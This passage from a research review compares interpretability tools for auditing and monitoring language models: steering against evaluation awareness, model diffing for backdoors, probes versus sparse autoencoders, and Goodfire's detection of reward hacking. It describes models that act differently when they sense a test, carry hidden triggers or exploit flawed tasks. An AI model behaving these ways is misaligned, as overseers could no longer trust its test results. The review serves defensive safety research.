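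The auditors added these vectors at every layer, with a negative strength to suppress awareness. A strength of 1 corresponded to the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. They used strengths down to −0.1, which generally left the text coherent. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, so the additions accumulate across layers and the total change may be considerably larger than a tenth of that average length.

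The vectors come from labelled examples, not an autoencoder. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to similar work on an earlier Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses the example to argue that researchers should choose methods by how well they perform on concrete safety tasks. Steering against evaluation awareness is probably the clearest practical use of steering in safety testing so far, but it lends little support to sparse autoencoders.

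On all six evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose for testing steering, a strength of 0.1 raised the measured awareness and −0.1 lowered it, as intended. They also reanalysed nine safety tests from the audit. The model showed almost no awareness on six of them to begin with. On the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced both the references to tests in the descriptions and the model's own remarks about tests.

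The model's remarks are better evidence than the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, because the steering vectors are added to every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. The descriptions could therefore change because the verbalizer picks up the added vector, even if the rest of the model ignored it. A separate experiment avoids this problem. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

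Even when suppression works, a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. The prompt that announces a test may also make the model more careful or more formal, and a vector taken from the difference between two prompts includes those changes too. Subtracting the vector could therefore make the model careless, and a careless model may misbehave more whether or not it represents that it is being tested. The studies of emotion vectors and of harmless features also showed that steering can increase blackmail or weaken refusals even when the vector is unrelated to tests.

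Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs normally and in 8 per cent when its evaluation awareness is suppressed. If steering with random vectors of the same length raises the rate to 7 per cent, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model. If the rate stays at 1 per cent with random vectors, the direction matters, but the developer still has to rule out that the steering made the model careless. The developer could do this by applying the same steering to tasks where recognising a test should make no difference, and counting ordinary mistakes.

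Good behaviour under suppression is reassuring only if the suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested. A model might represent the test in other ways that a single difference between prompts misses. In the six safety tests where measured awareness was close to zero from the start, rerunning the test with steering tells us little more.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

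An auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning and look only at what changed. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) calls this approach model diffing. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment used it with autoencoder features.

Shone and Dunlap make a similar comparison with neurons. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so every neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one, and the auditor doesn't need to train a dictionary or match features between two dictionaries. They applied this to models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems: emergent misalignment, backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it.

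Researchers found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that work from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions the neurons acquired in the original training, so an auditor can partly rely on what is already known about a neuron. Working from the weights is especially useful for finding backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour in the model's answers.

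Their other case study concerns unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers usually check whether it worked by asking the model questions and seeing if its accuracy has fallen. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that some worked much like a backdoor. A low score would not have revealed this, and someone who found a way around the mechanism might recover the knowledge.

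The models in these studies were easier to audit than many real ones would be, because someone had changed each in a particular way and the original was available for comparison. A trait that emerged gradually over a long training run might not stand out so clearly. The method also needs access to the weights of both versions, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors often don't.

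### Autoencoder features against plain probes

In monitoring, unlike auditing, the developer already knows what to look for, such as requests with harmful intent, and needs a detector that uses little enough compute to run all the time. Features seemed promising because a detector built from a few meaningful ones might rely less on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

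In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training examples. Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain linear probes, which performed very well and needed little computation. This was one of the main reasons the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

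Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from whether a headline appeared on a front page to whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with five standard methods that work directly on the model's activations.

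To compare methods fairly, researchers must choose between them before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether adding feature probes to the options would improve the practitioner's test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while the feature probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. The practitioner would switch to the feature probe and get a lower test score.

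Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have chosen a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured features, by cutting the training examples to as few as two, making one class rare or mislabelling some examples. On average, features brought no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty. On eight tasks whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language, the feature probe often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

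They looked into these failures by reading the features' descriptions. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight chosen features included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for objects related to scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant features improved results on new prompts in two of three tasks, including this one. So some of the features had reflected accidents of the training data, a weakness that features were supposed to avoid, though their readable descriptions made the problem easy to see.

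The researchers wanted features to succeed, but *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how they repeatedly found encouraging results that disappeared once they built a strong enough alternative for comparison. Their results apply to the autoencoders of the time and to probes that mostly read one token, so improved autoencoders could still do better.

### What plain probes can and cannot detect

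Plain probes need little labelled data and little computing time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. Using the direction added about 4 milliseconds to the model's normal computation.

The study also shows why a direction that detects harmful intent well can't be assumed to be the model's own concept of it. A direction computed from the last token was nearly perpendicular to directions computed, at the same layer, from the highest values across all tokens. Removing the last-token direction left the others almost intact. Several unrelated directions can therefore detect harmful intent in the same model, and the same difficulty arises for steering.

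*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether a probe keeps working after the model is trained further. In four model families, a probe for harmful requests remained about as accurate on two successors of the model it came from, although the successors' own directions for harmful requests had turned by up to 35°. Directions 35° apart still overlap heavily (their cosine is about 0.82). But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a developer who used one to block requests would turn away many people with innocent questions.

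Probes can also catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning conceals. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns models that exploit flaws in a task to get a high score without doing the intended work. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what the direction represented, they looked at the internet texts that activated it most, the same method used for autoencoder features. These texts included one about computers designed to do well only in speed tests and another about a machine learning system that hid information in an image to cheat.

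Goodfire then built probes for this behaviour, which caught cases that language models had missed when reading the written reasoning. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three leading open models, depending on the model and benchmark. The count is broad and includes cases where a model copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. This is a good example of detecting misbehaviour that outputs don't clearly show, but it used a labelled direction and a probe, with no dictionary of features.

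### Monitoring for hallucination and toxicity

The method behind the *Science* paper also works as a detector. In the 2025 version, Beaglehole and colleagues project each layer's activation onto one or more concept directions for that layer, then train a final predictor on the combined results from all layers. With one direction in each of 32 layers, for example, the predictor receives 32 numbers. Combining layers may make it easier to detect a concept that is weak in any single layer.

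The table shows accuracy on three hallucination benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B. The first column gives the best result that used the Recursive Feature Machine, and the second gives the best result from linear or logistic regression alone. GPT-4o was prompted to judge the same texts.

| Benchmark | Recursive Feature Machine | Regression only | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
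| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 46.2% |

On two of the benchmarks, the detectors were far more accurate than GPT-4o, even though they used a much smaller model. But they were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, while GPT-4o was given only instructions. HaluEval-Wild also tests a slightly different task, sorting users' questions into six types that tend to provoke hallucinations.

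The results were similar for toxic conversations, harmful requests and untruthful statements. The best detector always used the Recursive Feature Machine, combined several layers, or did both. For untruthful statements, the method beat GPT-4o only with the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Most of the advantage over GPT-4o comes from reading activations with labelled examples, and little comes from the more elaborate algorithm. Regression alone scored within 0.3 points of that algorithm on HaluEval, and the gaps on the other two benchmarks are smaller than the reported uncertainty of 3 to 6 points. These results support monitoring a model's activations, but neither they nor the steering results for this method depend on autoencoder features.

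### Finding what nobody has labelled

Defenders of features can reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Anyone who trains a probe must already have a concept in mind and examples of it. An autoencoder learns its features before anyone has chosen a concept, so it would be surprising if those features beat a detector fitted to the task. On this view, the proper use of features is to help auditors find things they would not have thought to look for.

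Developers need tools that can find misbehaviour nobody has anticipated. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the standard safety tests, so the tests cover only risks that somebody has already imagined. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is probably the best example of a discovery made with an autoencoder, since the researchers did not start with a list of personas to test.

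But the negative evidence extends beyond detection. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried features on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding accidental patterns and wrong labels in a dataset. The features found some, but so did simple methods without an autoencoder. In the search for the hidden objective, which was also a discovery task, a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't help, whereas the natural language autoencoder did. So the distinction between discovery and detection is sound, but it supports unsupervised tools in general more than it supports sparse autoencoders.

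The two kinds of tool can also be used in sequence. A natural language autoencoder is far too slow to monitor a model in constant use, and a probe can only detect a problem that someone has already named. An auditor could run the autoencoder on a few suspicious transcripts, collect labelled examples of any problem it reveals, and train a probe to detect more. Before training the probe, the auditor could use steering to check whether the suspected concept influences the behaviour.
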